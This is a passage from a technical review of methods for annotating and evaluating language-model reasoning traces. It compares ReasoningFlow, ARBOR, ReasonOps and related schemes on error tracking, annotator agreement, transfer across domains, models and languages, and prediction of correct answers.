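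Lee and colleagues calculate that avoiding all such crossings would mean removing about 42.6% of the links in their dataset. Much of the loss comes from their rule that a node's links must cover everything needed to judge it. A scheme that required only one premise per step would lose fewer links but would be less useful for checking the reasoning.

Reasoning traces also differ from edited prose because a model can only add text at the end, while an essayist can go back and put a claim before its evidence. Schemes for analysing arguments usually connect all the premises to one main claim, but a trace can contain several rival answers. The Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated news articles, defines many of its relations by connecting words such as "but" and "therefore", whereas no particular word connects a result to the plan it motivates.

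ReasoningFlow has a single "infer" link, so it describes inference in less detail than Rhetorical Structure Theory does. It adds detail mainly about plans, checks and opinions.

### Checks, doubts and assumptions

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models' later checks almost never corrected a wrong answer. ReasoningFlow suggests that more useful checks happen earlier. Models checked intermediate steps an average of 19.1 times per trace and complete answers 6.1 times.

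Lee and colleagues looked at cases in which a model explicitly corrected an intermediate step. A language model judged 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements to be correct. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often, in 20% of cases compared with 5% for the original steps. By this measure, correcting a step improves the reasoning, although the 64% also implies that models often replaced steps that were already correct.

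The opinions that models express about their own steps also give some indication of whether those steps are correct. On AIME and GPQA, 78.1% of steps with a positive reflection were correct, compared with 66.2% with an uncertain reflection and 45.6% with a negative one. The pattern held when GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, but the gap between positive and negative shrank from 29 percentage points to 15. The relationship is probably real, but its size depends on the annotator.

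Links also help distinguish some uses of assumptions. An "attack" link from an Assumption to a later Reasoning node usually means proof by contradiction, and a "proceed" link from one Assumption to another usually means that the model is working through cases. Lee and colleagues found 161 examples of the first pattern and 2,514 of the second, which together covered 41.9% of all assumptions. A grader could use these patterns to avoid penalising false statements that a model assumes deliberately. The rest include more ordinary assumptions, such as standard temperature and pressure in a chemistry problem.

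### What happens to errors

Because the graphs connect each conclusion to its premises, Lee and colleagues could follow errors through a trace. In the reasoning models' answers to AIME and GPQA questions:

- 79.6% of wrong steps never reached the final answer;
- 6.0% contributed to a correct final answer;
- 14.4% led to a wrong final answer.

These figures give equal weight to each of six combinations of model and benchmark, although GPQA accounts for 7,735 of the 8,134 errors. Pooling all the errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%.

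To see why so many errors had no effect, the researchers read 30 of the unused ones. In 40% of cases the model had changed its approach, and in another third it had corrected the error. A further 10% depended on an assumption that the model later rejected. Only 10% looked unused because the annotation lacked a link.

The result varies by model. On AIME, a third of GPT-oss's errors led to wrong answers, compared with 7% of DeepSeek-R1's. For Qwen2.5-32B, which has no reasoning training, the share was 63%. Several of these shares are based on only 60 to 215 errors.

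The share of unused errors is more reliable than the split among the rest. When GPT-5.1 annotated DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the unused share barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, while the share that contributed to a right one rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The errors are also uncertain because a language model identified them. People who reviewed 153 of its decisions considered 61% definite errors, 19% partial errors and 20% not errors.

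Even with these reservations, the finding is a problem for methods that reject any trace containing a mistake, because they would discard many sound solutions in which the model made an error and recovered.

### Following what a model has established

A ReasoningFlow graph can show that a model gave up on one approach and tried another, but not whether the first approach could still have worked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, published in October 2026, determine this by tracking what the model has established at every point. Their method has three parts:

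1. **A parser.** A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, gives each step one of seven operations and rewrites its content in a fixed vocabulary. In a puzzle about neighbours, "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact.
2. **An engine.** An ordinary program applies each operation to a tree. Every node holds a result together with everything established on the way to it. The program also computes whether a new result follows, whether a correct solution is still reachable from a node, and whether a final answer is correct.
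3. **Failure rules.** The program compares each step with the tree as it stood just before.

| Operation | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|
| DERIVE | Adds a result, or several alternatives |
| ASSUME | Opens a branch with a hypothesis |
| VERIFY | Records the outcome of a check |
| PRUNE | Closes a branch |
| CONFIRM | Commits to an answer |
| RESTATE | Records that the model repeated a result |
| META | None, as for "Let me see" |

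The rules define eleven failures in three groups. *Repetition* includes deriving a result again, or rechecking one when nothing it depends on has changed. *Underthinking* includes abandoning a branch that could still succeed. It also includes searching elsewhere after finding a correct and complete solution, which other researchers call overthinking. *Unsupported deduction* includes deriving something the earlier results don't allow, rejecting a good branch for a false reason, and committing to a wrong answer.

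Whether a repeated calculation counts as a failure depends on its purpose. In one trace, a model has to make 24 from 2, 2, 3 and 3. It tries (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), gets 30 and rejects it, then three steps later proposes (2 × 3) × (2 + 3). Although the wording differs, the engine identifies the same calculation with the same purpose and records a repetition. If the second calculation had served a new goal, the engine would have treated it as legitimate reuse.

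### Comparing ARBOR with cue words and other signals

Li and colleagues tested ARBOR on traces from the open model Qwen3-8B for ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), the 24 Game, and PlanBench (planning sequences of actions, such as moving blocks into a stack). Four language-model researchers then reviewed a sample of the steps that ARBOR and several simpler methods had flagged.

In the table, precision is the share of a method's flagged steps that the reviewers confirmed. Recall is the share of all confirmed steps that the method flagged. A process reward model is a language model trained to score individual steps.

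| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| | Repeated phrases | 49% | 31% |
| | Similar neighbouring passages | 62% | 45% |
| Abandoning a branch or subgoal too early | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| | Cue words | 27% | 62% |
| Continuing after a correct solution | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| | Redundancy after the answer | 11% | 13% |
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
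| | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| | Low token confidence | 11% | 11% |

Part of ARBOR's large advantage on unsupported deductions comes from having more information about the task. Its engine has each puzzle's rules and can work out or look up the solution, while the process reward model receives only the text and was built for mathematics. The study doesn't separate the effect of this information from the benefit of tracking earlier results. The samples were also small, with at most 45 steps for each method in each category, and only one person read each step.

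For repetition and early abandonment, ARBOR was about as precise as the best simple method. Reviewers often couldn't tell from the text whether an abandoned approach could still have worked. After seeing the engine's calculation for 11 undecided cases, the reviewers settled nine and agreed with the engine on seven.

The engine's calculation also shows why cue words are a poor sign of underthinking. At half of the switches marked by a cue word, the model was leaving a branch that could no longer lead to a correct solution. In one ZebraLogic trace, a cue word marks a switch at step 86, where the model leaves a case that could still work, and another at step 113, where it moves on after correctly ruling out the other case. Some developers discourage such words to keep a model from giving up too soon, but this could suppress useful switches as often as harmful ones.

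Like ReasoningFlow, ARBOR found that final answers depend on few of the errors in a trace. The final answer depended on only 6% of the invalid derivations in ZebraLogic, 14% in the 24 Game and 9% in PlanBench. Wrong answers depended on at least one invalid derivation more often than correct answers did (35% versus 15% in ZebraLogic, 65% versus 1% in the 24 Game and 79% versus 13% in PlanBench).

The two studies give different impressions of how well models catch their mistakes, mainly because they examine different sets of steps. ReasoningFlow's improvement from 64% to 84% covers only steps that a model explicitly corrected. Li and colleagues started from every invalid derivation and found that 40–59% were never checked. The first later check caught 5–31%, depending on the task, and passed the rest.

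When a model abandoned a good branch, the trace was hardly more likely to end with a wrong answer, but the model typically spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere before returning to it, if it returned at all.

### The polynomial trace in ARBOR

ARBOR has no vocabulary for polynomials, so someone would first have to write one. It could contain facts such as "r is a root" and a program that substitutes r into the equation. The operations would then be roughly these, with the same node numbers as in the graph:

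| Nodes | Operation | What the engine records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RESTATE | The model repeated the question |
| 3 | DERIVE | Eight alternatives: ±1, ±2, ±7 and ±14 |
| 5–6 | DERIVE | 1 is a root |
| 7 | DERIVE | −2 is a root |
| 9 | VERIFY | The claim that 1 is a root passed a check |
| 11 | ASSUME | The remaining roots aren't integers |
| 14 | DERIVE | The factored polynomial |
| 15 | CONFIRM | The answer is 1 and −2 |
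| 2, 4, 8, 10, 12, 13 | META | Nothing |

The engine tests only whether a result is right, so it would accept node 7 because −2 is a root. Unlike the ReasoningFlow graph, it would not show that the trace contains no calculation for this root. It also would not distinguish between a plan, a doubt and a recalled theorem unless the vocabulary included them.

How the designer defines a complete solution would matter even more. By node 7, the model has found both integer roots. If that counts as a complete solution, the engine would flag the recheck as a failure, because the model is still working after finding the answer. If a complete solution also has to rule out the other six candidates for integer roots, the recheck is not a failure, because the model hasn't yet done so. This problem hardly arises in the 24 Game, since anyone who reaches 24 with the right numbers can see that the puzzle is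 finished.

### Detail about each step or coverage of many tasks

| Scheme | Identifies the claim a check tests | Links later steps to an assumption | Determines whether an abandoned branch could still succeed | Needs a vocabulary and solution checks for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thoughtology* | No | No | No | No |
| LCoT2Tree | No | No | No | No |
| ReJump | Yes | No | No | No |
| ReasoningFlow | Yes | Yes | No | No |
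| ARBOR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ARBOR gives the most information about whether a step helped, but only for tasks whose possible solutions a program can search and check. Li and colleagues exclude open-ended reasoning, mathematical proofs and the work of AI agents for this reason. They also adjusted the parser to the way Qwen3 models write and tested it only on that family, so anyone using it on another family would have to adjust it and test its accuracy again. By the definition used for other schemes, ARBOR is rigid about the task and the model, but not about wording. ReasoningFlow, in contrast, uses the same labels for a competition problem, a chemistry question and a debate about flag burning, but needs a separate judge to decide whether any step is right.

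Some uses need less detail than either scheme provides. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*) represent traces as directed acyclic graphs to compare them in pairs, then train a reward model on the comparisons. Choosing among traces with this model improved results by up to 19.3%, and using it during reinforcement learning improved them by up to 3.9%.

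One can also assess whether a step has support without building a vocabulary for the task. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, use a language model to judge whether a set of earlier statements supports a later one. A program then works backwards, counting a statement as supported if at least one such set supports it and every member of that set can be traced back to the question in the same way.

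Two arrows into a conclusion could mean that it needs both premises or that either would be enough. Grouping premises into sets shows which is meant. ReasoningFlow has annotators record the smallest sufficient set, so they have to leave out any alternative. Alternatives matter when a premise turns out to be false, because a second, independent set of premises would still support the conclusion.

Kohli and colleagues tested the method on olympiad mathematics and on explanations that a language model wrote for 40 real clinical cases. Physicians had marked each of the 305 statements in these explanations as correct, incorrect, partly true or inconclusive. When language models judged the statements directly, they recognised only 4–41% of those that weren't fully correct. Kohli and colleagues report that tracing how the statements support one another was more reliable, and they used the same instructions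 for medicine and mathematics. But the method examines only this support, so if an explanation starts from a false medical claim, everything that follows logically from it can still count as supported.

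## Checking reliability and transfer to new domains and models

A scheme is reliable if different annotators apply it in the same way. It transfers if they still do so, and the labels still fit, when the model or the subject changes. The designers of ReasonOps, ThinkARM and ReasoningFlow all measured agreement, but between different kinds of annotators:

| Scheme | Who agrees with whom | Sample | Kappa or alpha |
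|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonOps, operators | Dictionary and three language models | 350 units | 0.65–0.72 |
| ThinkARM, labels | People and GPT-5 | 7,067 sentences | 0.83 |
| ReasoningFlow, labels | Two people | 1,657 steps | 0.89 |
| ReasoningFlow, links | Two people | 122,630 pairs of steps | 0.92 |
| ReasoningFlow, labels | People and the best language model | The same traces | 0.82 |
| ReasoningFlow, links | People and the best language model | The same traces | 0.68 |

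The table is not a ranking of the schemes, because their tests differ in difficulty. It is harder for two people to agree on what a step does than for a language model to recognise which dictionary entry a phrase came from.

### ReasonOps and its judges

Lee, Queen and Zou used language models instead of human annotators. They took 50 units for each of the seven operators and asked the models to choose the operator that fitted each unit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same operator as the ReasonOps dictionary for 69.7% of the 350 units.

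Part of that is luck. Each operator makes up exactly a seventh of the sample, so a judge who guesses without reading will match the dictionary about a seventh of the time, or 14.3%, whichever operators it prefers. With that as the chance agreement, kappa is:

κ = (0.697 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) = 0.554 / 0.857 ≈ 0.65

The same calculation gives 0.67 for GPT-5.4-Mini, which matched 71.7% of the units, and 0.72 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which matched 76.0%. Both values are close to 0.67, the more lenient of the two common thresholds, and well below the stricter one, 0.80. With only 350 units, each value could be off by about 0.06 in either direction.

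That margin matters for the number of operators, which Lee, Queen and Zou chose by the highest kappa with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Number of groups | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.604 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.558 |

If these samples were about as large as the later one, the lead of seven groups over nine is within the margin of error. The highest of six uncertain values also tends to be high by luck, which may be why the same judge reached 0.693 here but only 0.65 in the final validation. Lee, Queen and Zou don't explain this gap, but a different prompt could also account for it, since Sonnet's kappa rose to 0.70 when the prompt included three example units per operator.

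Sonnet therefore helped choose the number seven and then served as one of the judges that confirmed the result. It also named the operators. This is poor practice, but it probably didn't produce the agreement, because the two judges that had no part in the choice agreed with the dictionary more often than Sonnet did.

The bigger weakness is that the judges' instructions listed the 12 most common openings for each operator, and the units they labelled still included their opening words. A judge could match "wait let me" to the list for BACKTRACKING without considering what the model was doing. The test therefore shows that the seven groups of phrases are recognisable, but it is much weaker evidence that the operators describe the function of a whole unit. A stricter test would delete the opening words and ask the judge to label what remained. It would also test the unit boundaries, which the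 judges were given.

### Equal kappa, different counts

Li and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with human labels, which is closer to a test of function. The two sets agreed on 86.3% of sentences. Chance agreement is roughly 20%, higher than in ReasonOps because about a third of the sentences are labeled "Implement", and kappa is 0.83. Choosing GPT-5 as the best of four models on the same sentences could have inflated its score. Any inflation must be small, since GPT-4.1 also reached 0.83.

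Yet these two models would give a researcher quite different results. The published tables of their errors make it possible to count how often each model used each label:

| Label | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 1,407 | 1,115 | 1,561 |
| Implement | 2,666 | 2,976 | 2,670 |
| Explore | 654 | 677 | 562 |
| Verify | 1,148 | 1,249 | 855 |

(Over all eight labels the counts add up to 7,799 sentences, although Li and colleagues give the size of the set as 7,067.)

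GPT-4.1 labeled almost a third less of the same text as verification than GPT-5 did. Kappa doesn't show this because it treats all mistakes alike, whether they cancel out or all go in the same direction. Studies of reasoning traces mostly report how much of a model's trace gets each label, so a researcher who changes annotators halfway could mistake the effect for a difference between the models being studied. Publishing the full table of errors, as Li and colleagues did, lets readers check whether an annotator's mistakes favor some labels over others.

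Their comparison also uses a single set of human labels as its reference, so the kappa of 0.83 doesn't measure how often two people would agree. The labelled sentences come from only nine problems, all in mathematics. People and models worked from the same guidebook, which assigns some phrases to particular labels, so they could agree on those phrases even where the assigned label is odd.

### People agree on links, models less so

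ReasoningFlow provides the best evidence that people can apply a detailed scheme consistently. Two annotators separately labeled each of 31 traces, deciding for every pair of steps whether a link existed and, if so, which of 14 kinds it was. Their alpha for links was 0.92, which is very high for so many kinds. The most common disagreement about step labels was between "Reasoning" and another label. For example, one annotator read a remark about using the midpoint formula as reasoning, and the other read it as a plan. Such disagreements also lead to disagreements about links, because the link to a step that follows from reasoning is labeled "infer", while the link to a step that carries out a plan is labeled "execute".

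The conditions were favourable, however. The four annotators were Lee and colleagues, so they knew the scheme better than an outsider would. They all started from boundaries that one of them had drawn. All 31 traces came from one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. None was a debate, although debates make up 120 of the 1,260 traces in the larger dataset.

Language models labelled that larger dataset, and they are much less reliable at finding links. The best model's F1 score against the human annotations was 0.646. F1 combines the share of a model's links that are right with the share of the human links that it finds, so 65% on both would give an F1 of 0.65. The score may overstate the models' reliability, because they were given the human boundaries and because Lee and colleagues had refined their instructions after discussing disagreements on the same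 traces. For 289 of the 1,260 traces, the larger Gemini model failed repeatedly, so a smaller one with an F1 of 0.583 labelled them instead.

Lee and colleagues also had a person correct the automatic annotations of 30 traces, and the automatic links had an F1 of 0.869 against the corrected versions. A reviewer who starts from a plausible graph will leave in many links they would not have drawn themselves, and Lee and colleagues expect that annotation from scratch would give a lower score. The gap between 0.65 and 0.87 suggests that a good part of the mismatch comes from links that are defensible but not the ones the annotators chose. This may not matter much for counting common patterns, but a single missing link can change the result when tracing whether a particular error reached the final answer.

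### What it means that every benchmark contains all seven operators

The main evidence that ReasonOps transfers is that all seven operators occur in all twelve models and all eight benchmarks. The pivot filter and the clustering already make this result likely. K-means assigns every phrase to a group and returns exactly as many groups as the researcher requests. If Lee, Queen and Zou had asked for eleven groups, they would very likely have found eleven operators in every benchmark.

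Even seven random groups of pivots would almost certainly pass this test. A more informative test would be to derive operators separately from the mathematics traces and the programming traces, then check whether the two sets of groups matched. Lee, Queen and Zou don't report doing this.

The filter is less strict about models. A phrase that only one model uses can become a pivot if it occurs in 100 of that model's traces, and each model contributed about 3,720. The dictionary therefore probably includes habitual phrases of the twelve models in the corpus but lacks those of other models. Counting how many sentences in a new model's traces begin with a known pivot would be easy and would give a good early sign of whether the dictionary still works.

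Lee, Queen and Zou train classifiers in ReasonOps to predict which answers are correct, but they do not test them on new benchmarks or models. One version trains on a single benchmark at a time. The other, which they call "cross-dataset", trains on problems from six benchmarks together and is tested on different problems from the same six. Lee, Queen and Zou acknowledge in their limitations that transfer between models is limited, because how often each operator appears depends partly on the model, but they give no figure.

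ReasonOps has therefore not yet passed the test implied by Lee, Queen and Zou's criticism of earlier schemes, and they didn't apply that test to the earlier schemes either.

### Do traces differ more by model or by domain?

ReasonOps and ReasoningFlow seem to disagree about what makes traces differ. For ReasonOps, Lee, Queen and Zou trained a classifier to identify which of the twelve models had produced a trace. It was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, and they conclude that each model family has a distinctive fingerprint. Lee and colleagues found that ReasoningFlow graphs group by domain more than by model.

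Their analysis counts triplets of a label, a link and another label, such as a reasoning step from which the model infers another. They measured how common each triplet was for every combination of five models and three domains, then plotted the combinations so that similar ones lay close together. The main clusters were mathematics, science and debate. Debates often had one plan leading to the next, as the model went through its arguments in order. Mathematics had long runs of inference, and science questions had more conclusions that confirmed earlier ones.

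The reasoning models were also much more alike than the ordinary models from the same two developers. On a measure of the difference between two distributions, where 0 means identical, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were 0.010 apart, while Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 were 0.083 apart.

Phrasing probably explains much of the contrast. The ReasonOps classifier used 117 features that describe the operators, such as how often each occurs and which follows which, and 8,000 that record the words in the opening phrases. A model that habitually writes "we need" is easy to recognise whether or not it reasons differently. ReasoningFlow's triplets contain no wording, and the models look more alike in them. Results for the 117 operator features alone would settle part of the question, but Lee, Queen and Zou report only the combined result.

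The classifier's mistakes are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. It most often confused two R1-Distill models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, attributing 41% of the Llama version's traces to the Qwen version and 29% of the Qwen version's traces to the Llama version. Both had learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, so they could have picked up its phrases, its habits of reasoning or both. The two Claude models were the next most similar pair, with 21–26% of each one's traces attributed to the other.

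The two findings are also partly compatible. A classifier needs only small, consistent differences between models, and these can exist even where the subject has a larger effect on the average trace. ReasoningFlow's domains were also further apart, since a debate about flag burning and a competition problem have less in common than two exam questions do. LOT, which keeps adding features until it can tell two models apart, found behaviours that go beyond phrasing, such as writing Python functions to answer mathematics questions. So models do differ in how they work, but the 79.9% figure doesn't measure by how much.

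### Programming is more than one domain

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, studied four kinds of programming task: writing new code, predicting a program's output, fixing faults, and translating a program into another language. They labelled 3,376 traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a smaller model distilled from it with eight actions designed for code, such as "implementation planning" and "code construction". Language models applied the labels, and two people who checked a sample agreed with them at a kappa of 0.82.

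The traces differed sharply between tasks. In 91% of DeepSeek-R1's traces for writing code, the model understood the problem, designed a solution, planned the implementation and verified it, in that order, sometimes with other actions in between. Only 17% of its traces for the other three tasks contained that sequence. When it predicted a program's output, it tended to go straight from understanding the problem to alternating between verification and reflection. When it fixed faults, it changed the code and then checked again. Yin and colleagues searched for sequences that set one task apart from the others and measured them on the same traces, which makes the contrasts look somewhat larger than they would on new data, but that alone can't explain a gap between 91% and 17%.

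A scheme tested only on writing new code has not been tested on programming in general. Verification also plays different roles in different programming tasks. When a model traces a program without running it, most of the work is checking each value. A reader who saw only that a high share of steps were labeled "verify" might mistake this for uncertainty.

Yin and colleagues also ran a proper test of transfer to new models, which ReasonOps lacks. They trained classifiers on DeepSeek-R1's traces alone to identify the task from 57 features of the action sequence. The classifiers were right about 86% of the time on other traces from that model. Without retraining, they reached 83% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 84–85% on GLM-5.1, which comes from a different developer. Guessing would give 25%. The eight actions evidently carry much the same information about the task in traces from models that weren't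 used to design the test. This supports the view that the task strongly affects a trace whichever model writes it.

But the scheme achieves this partly by using labels that don't apply to other subjects. "Code construction" has no meaning in a legal argument, but without it the scheme could not describe a cycle of changing code and rechecking it. ThinkARM would label both planning and writing code with broader terms, and would lose some of what distinguishes the tasks.

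### Traces in other languages

All the traces in ReasonOps are in English. Its dictionary would fail on a trace in Swahili because no sentence would begin with a known pivot, so no new unit would start. Rerunning the whole pipeline on Swahili traces might work. Japanese, Chinese and Thai would need further changes because they don't put spaces between words, so a program can't find the first three words by splitting on spaces. Japanese also puts verbs and negation at the end of the sentence, so the opening contains less of what the dictionary relies on.

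Describing such traces matters because the language a model reasons in can affect whether it gets the answer right. In *Beyond Input Understanding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models mathematics problems in English and made them reason in one of eleven other languages. On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B solved 53.6% when it reasoned in English. It averaged 44.5% in languages with plenty of training text, such as French and Chinese, and 2.0% in Swahili and Telugu. When the problem was in Swahili or Telugu and the reasoning was in English, it solved 29.2%. Misunderstanding the question can't explain the drop to 2.0%, since the question was in English.

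To find out what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues avoided phrases altogether and looked for mathematical content:

1. A language model writes five English solutions to each problem.
2. Another model turns each solution into a graph of checkable results, such as r = 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, with arrows from each result to those that depend on it.
3. The same model reads the trace, in whatever language, and marks each result as established, attempted, wrong or missing. A trace that stops at 16 − 3 has attempted the example above, and one that arrives at r = 11 has got it wrong.

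They then calculate the share of results that the trace established, and the share of arrows for which it established both linked results in a workable order. Traces in Swahili and Telugu typically omitted more necessary results, broke the order of dependence more often and contained more harmful steps.

This method depends far less on wording than a dictionary of English phrases does, because an equation looks the same in any language. But it needs reference solutions, so it works only where a problem has a known answer and a limited number of routes to it. A valid solution that differs from all five references would appear to have gaps. The method also does not record plans or doubts, because these are not mathematical results.

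ThinkARM and ReasoningFlow might work on traces in other languages, since their labels name functions that exist in any language and a language model can read Swahili, for example. But the examples in their guidebooks are in English, and neither scheme has been tested for agreement on traces in another language.

### Agents, summaries and terse reasoning

A model working as an agent alternates between reasoning and actions, such as searching the web or running a program. Its most important check may be an action. If the model writes "Running the tests" and then runs them, the evidence that its code works is in the test output, which the model didn't write. A scheme that labels only the model's prose would cover the announcement but not the check itself. The "Context" label in ReasoningFlow's guide covers tool responses as well as the user's question, but the guide has no separate label for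 the action that produced the response, and ReasoningFlow's dataset contains no traces from agents.

Lee, Queen and Zou leave agents to future work. They suggest that their method might work particularly well for agents, because the available actions vary so much between systems that a list chosen in advance would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to derive labels from the traces, but the filter that requires phrases to occur in several benchmarks would remove actions specific to one system.

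Researchers may also receive a summary instead of the trace itself, because some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which another model may have written. A summary can leave out false starts and repeated checks, and its sentence openings may reflect the summariser's style. Lee, Queen and Zou describe the traces from all twelve models as raw. For the two Claude models, they used the "thinking" blocks returned by Anthropic's interface, and they don't report checking whether these contained full traces or summaries.

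If the Claude models' reasoning traces were summaries, their operator profiles would partly describe the summariser. A shared summariser would also help explain why the classifier confused the two Claude models with each other. The other ten models would be unaffected. Where a developer charges for the full reasoning, researchers can roughly check whether a trace is a summary by comparing the number of tokens billed with the number in the text they received.

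Even a complete trace may contain little text for a scheme to label. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that a recent frontier model reasons in terse text and leaves out elementary steps. Fewer labelled checks in such a model's traces could mean either that it checks less or that it writes down fewer of its checks.

### A held-out test

Researchers could measure the complaint against earlier schemes directly, and at moderate cost. They would need traces from models and domains that none of the schemes' designers used when they wrote their rules. GLM-5.1 could serve as the new model, and debugging and moral dilemmas as the new domains. Together with familiar material, this gives four sets of traces:

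| | Familiar models | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics and science** | Starting point | Effect of changing the model |
| **Debugging and moral dilemmas** | Effect of changing the domain | Effect of changing both |

The test could then run as follows:

1. **Freeze the schemes.** Before anyone opens the new traces, fix the ReasonOps dictionary, the guidebooks for ThinkARM and ReasoningFlow, and the language models that apply them. Add a "none of these" label to each scheme.
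2. **Have outsiders annotate.** Two people who designed none of the schemes label about 1,000 units from each set, in passages from at least 100 traces. They draw the boundaries themselves on a subset. For ReasonOps, they see the descriptions of the operators but not the lists of openings.
3. **Measure agreement in each set.** Calculate kappa between the two people and between people and the automatic labels, and publish the full tables of errors. With 1,000 units per set, a fall in kappa of about 0.1 should be detectable, even allowing for the fact that units from the same trace resemble one another.
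4. **Change only the wording.** Rewrite a sample of units with different openings, for example "I need to" for "we need to", or "Hold on" for "Wait". After people confirm that the function is the same, count how many labels change.
5. **Ask questions that belong to no scheme.** For each passage, the annotators note whether the model checks an earlier claim, which claim it is, whether the check confirms it, and whether the model then changes its method. Other people try to answer the same questions from a scheme's labels and links alone, without the text.

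Steps 3 and 4 measure rigidity. Step 5 measures expressiveness and, unlike kappa, allows a fair comparison between schemes with different labels. A scheme with one label for everything would have perfect agreement and be unaffected by any change of wording, but nobody could use it to answer the questions.

The researchers should set their thresholds in advance, for example calling a scheme rigid if kappa falls by more than 0.1 on new material or if rewording changes more than a tenth of the labels. They should also run the ReasonOps pipeline from scratch on the new traces and compare the resulting groups with the original seven operators. If the old phrase dictionary fails on the new traces but the new groups resemble the original operators, the operators are general and only the dictionary needs updating. If the groups differ too, the seven operators describe only the original corpus.

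## Whether the labels predict correct answers and reflect the model's computation

A scheme could pass the held-out test above and still describe nothing that affects the answer. Researchers have checked whether labels predict which traces reach correct answers, and have looked inside models to see whether the labelled steps influence what the model does next.

### Predicting correctness within a problem

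A predictor can score well on ordinary AUC by tracking how hard the problems are. If traces on hard problems contain more hesitations and are also wrong more often, a count of hesitations will separate right traces from wrong ones fairly well, but it may not help anyone choose between two attempts at the same problem.

Lee, Queen and Zou therefore report a within-problem AUC for ReasonOps. They compare each correct trace only with incorrect traces on the same problem, calculate an AUC for each problem, and average the results. A problem with two correct and three incorrect traces gives six pairs, so a predictor that ranks the correct trace above the incorrect one in four of them scores 4/6, or 0.67.

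The data consist of 33,209 traces on 586 problems from six benchmarks. The main predictor is a small neural network that reads only the sequence of operators. It learns from one set of problems and makes predictions on others. The table compares it with three simpler methods. In self-checking, the model that wrote a trace rereads it and predicts whether the answer is right.

| Benchmark | Operator sequence | Count of units beginning with "wait" | Trace length | Self-checking |
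|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.801 | 0.679 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.426 | 0.496 |
| GPQA | 0.691 | 0.602 | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.645 | 0.501 | 0.559 | 0.578 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.635 | 0.633 | 0.587 | 0.520 |
| MATH | 0.612 | 0.483 | 0.407 | 0.504 |
| Overall | 0.701 | 0.600 | 0.507 | 0.512 |

With only the first half of each trace, the network still reaches 0.664 overall.

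The advantage over simpler methods depends heavily on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, counting the word "wait" works just as well. On MATH, trace length scores below 0.5, so it usually ranks pairs the wrong way round. Reversing its predictions would give 0.593, close to the network's 0.612. The overall figure also leaves out two of the eight benchmarks. Lee, Queen and Zou excluded one of them, BIG-Bench Hard, partly because the operators predicted almost nothing there.

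These models did poorly at checking their own traces, but that isn't evidence that the operators contain more information than the text. The network learned from thousands of traces marked right or wrong, and the self-checking models had no such training.

### The predictor may be recognising stronger models

Comparing traces from the same problem controls for difficulty but not for differences between models. Each of the 12 models attempted every problem up to five times, and some models are right more often than others.

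Suppose a strong model solves a problem in four of five attempts and a weak model in one of five. That gives five correct traces and five incorrect ones, which form 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. A predictor that uses only the model's identity, and scores the strong model's traces higher, ranks 16 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on eight. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 20/25, or 0.80, although it can't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts by the same model.

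ReasonOps features help to identify models, as the previous section described. The network's input doesn't include opening phrases, but the network can still distinguish models by how often they use each operator. Separating the training problems from the test problems doesn't prevent this, because the same 12 models appear in both sets.

The results for partial traces are consistent with this explanation. After 10% of a trace, the network's AUC is 0.605, so it has already made about half of its eventual gain over chance. A model's habits show from the first few sentences, before it has had much opportunity to make mistakes. But a good start may also help the model reach the correct answer, so these results don't confirm the explanation.

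Lee, Queen and Zou could use their existing data to find out how much of the 0.701 comes from the quality of the reasoning. They could compare only traces by the same model on the same problem, or test a predictor whose only input is which model wrote the trace. They report neither control, so the contribution of reasoning quality remains unknown.

### A right answer marked wrong

Lee, Queen and Zou list the polynomial trace as incorrect, although its answer is right. The trace shows that 1 is a root of x⁴ + 5x³ + 9x² − x − 14, and substituting −2 gives 16 − 40 + 36 + 2 − 14 = 0, so −2 is also a root. The grading program may have made an error or rejected the format of the answer, or the model may have written something different in its final response, which Lee, Queen and Zou don't print.

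An error rate can't be estimated from a single case, but even a few such cases would matter on MATH. Of its 5,794 traces, 94.6% were graded correct, which leaves only about 310 graded incorrect. If a few dozen of these were actually right, the predictor would learn partly from grading errors, and its AUC would probably fall towards 0.5. This could be one reason MATH has the lowest score in the table.

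### Hesitation on easy and hard problems

Lee, Queen and Zou also sort the seven operators into two groups. They call INITIATING, GROUNDING, INFERRING and CONSTRAINING "committal" because these move the solution forward. The other three, QUALIFYING, BACKTRACKING and HYPOTHESIZING, are "reflective". For each trace, they subtract the reflective share of units from the committal share. They count a problem as easy if more than two thirds of the models solve it and as hard if fewer than a third do.

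| Problems | Balance in correct traces | Balance in incorrect traces | AUC of the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
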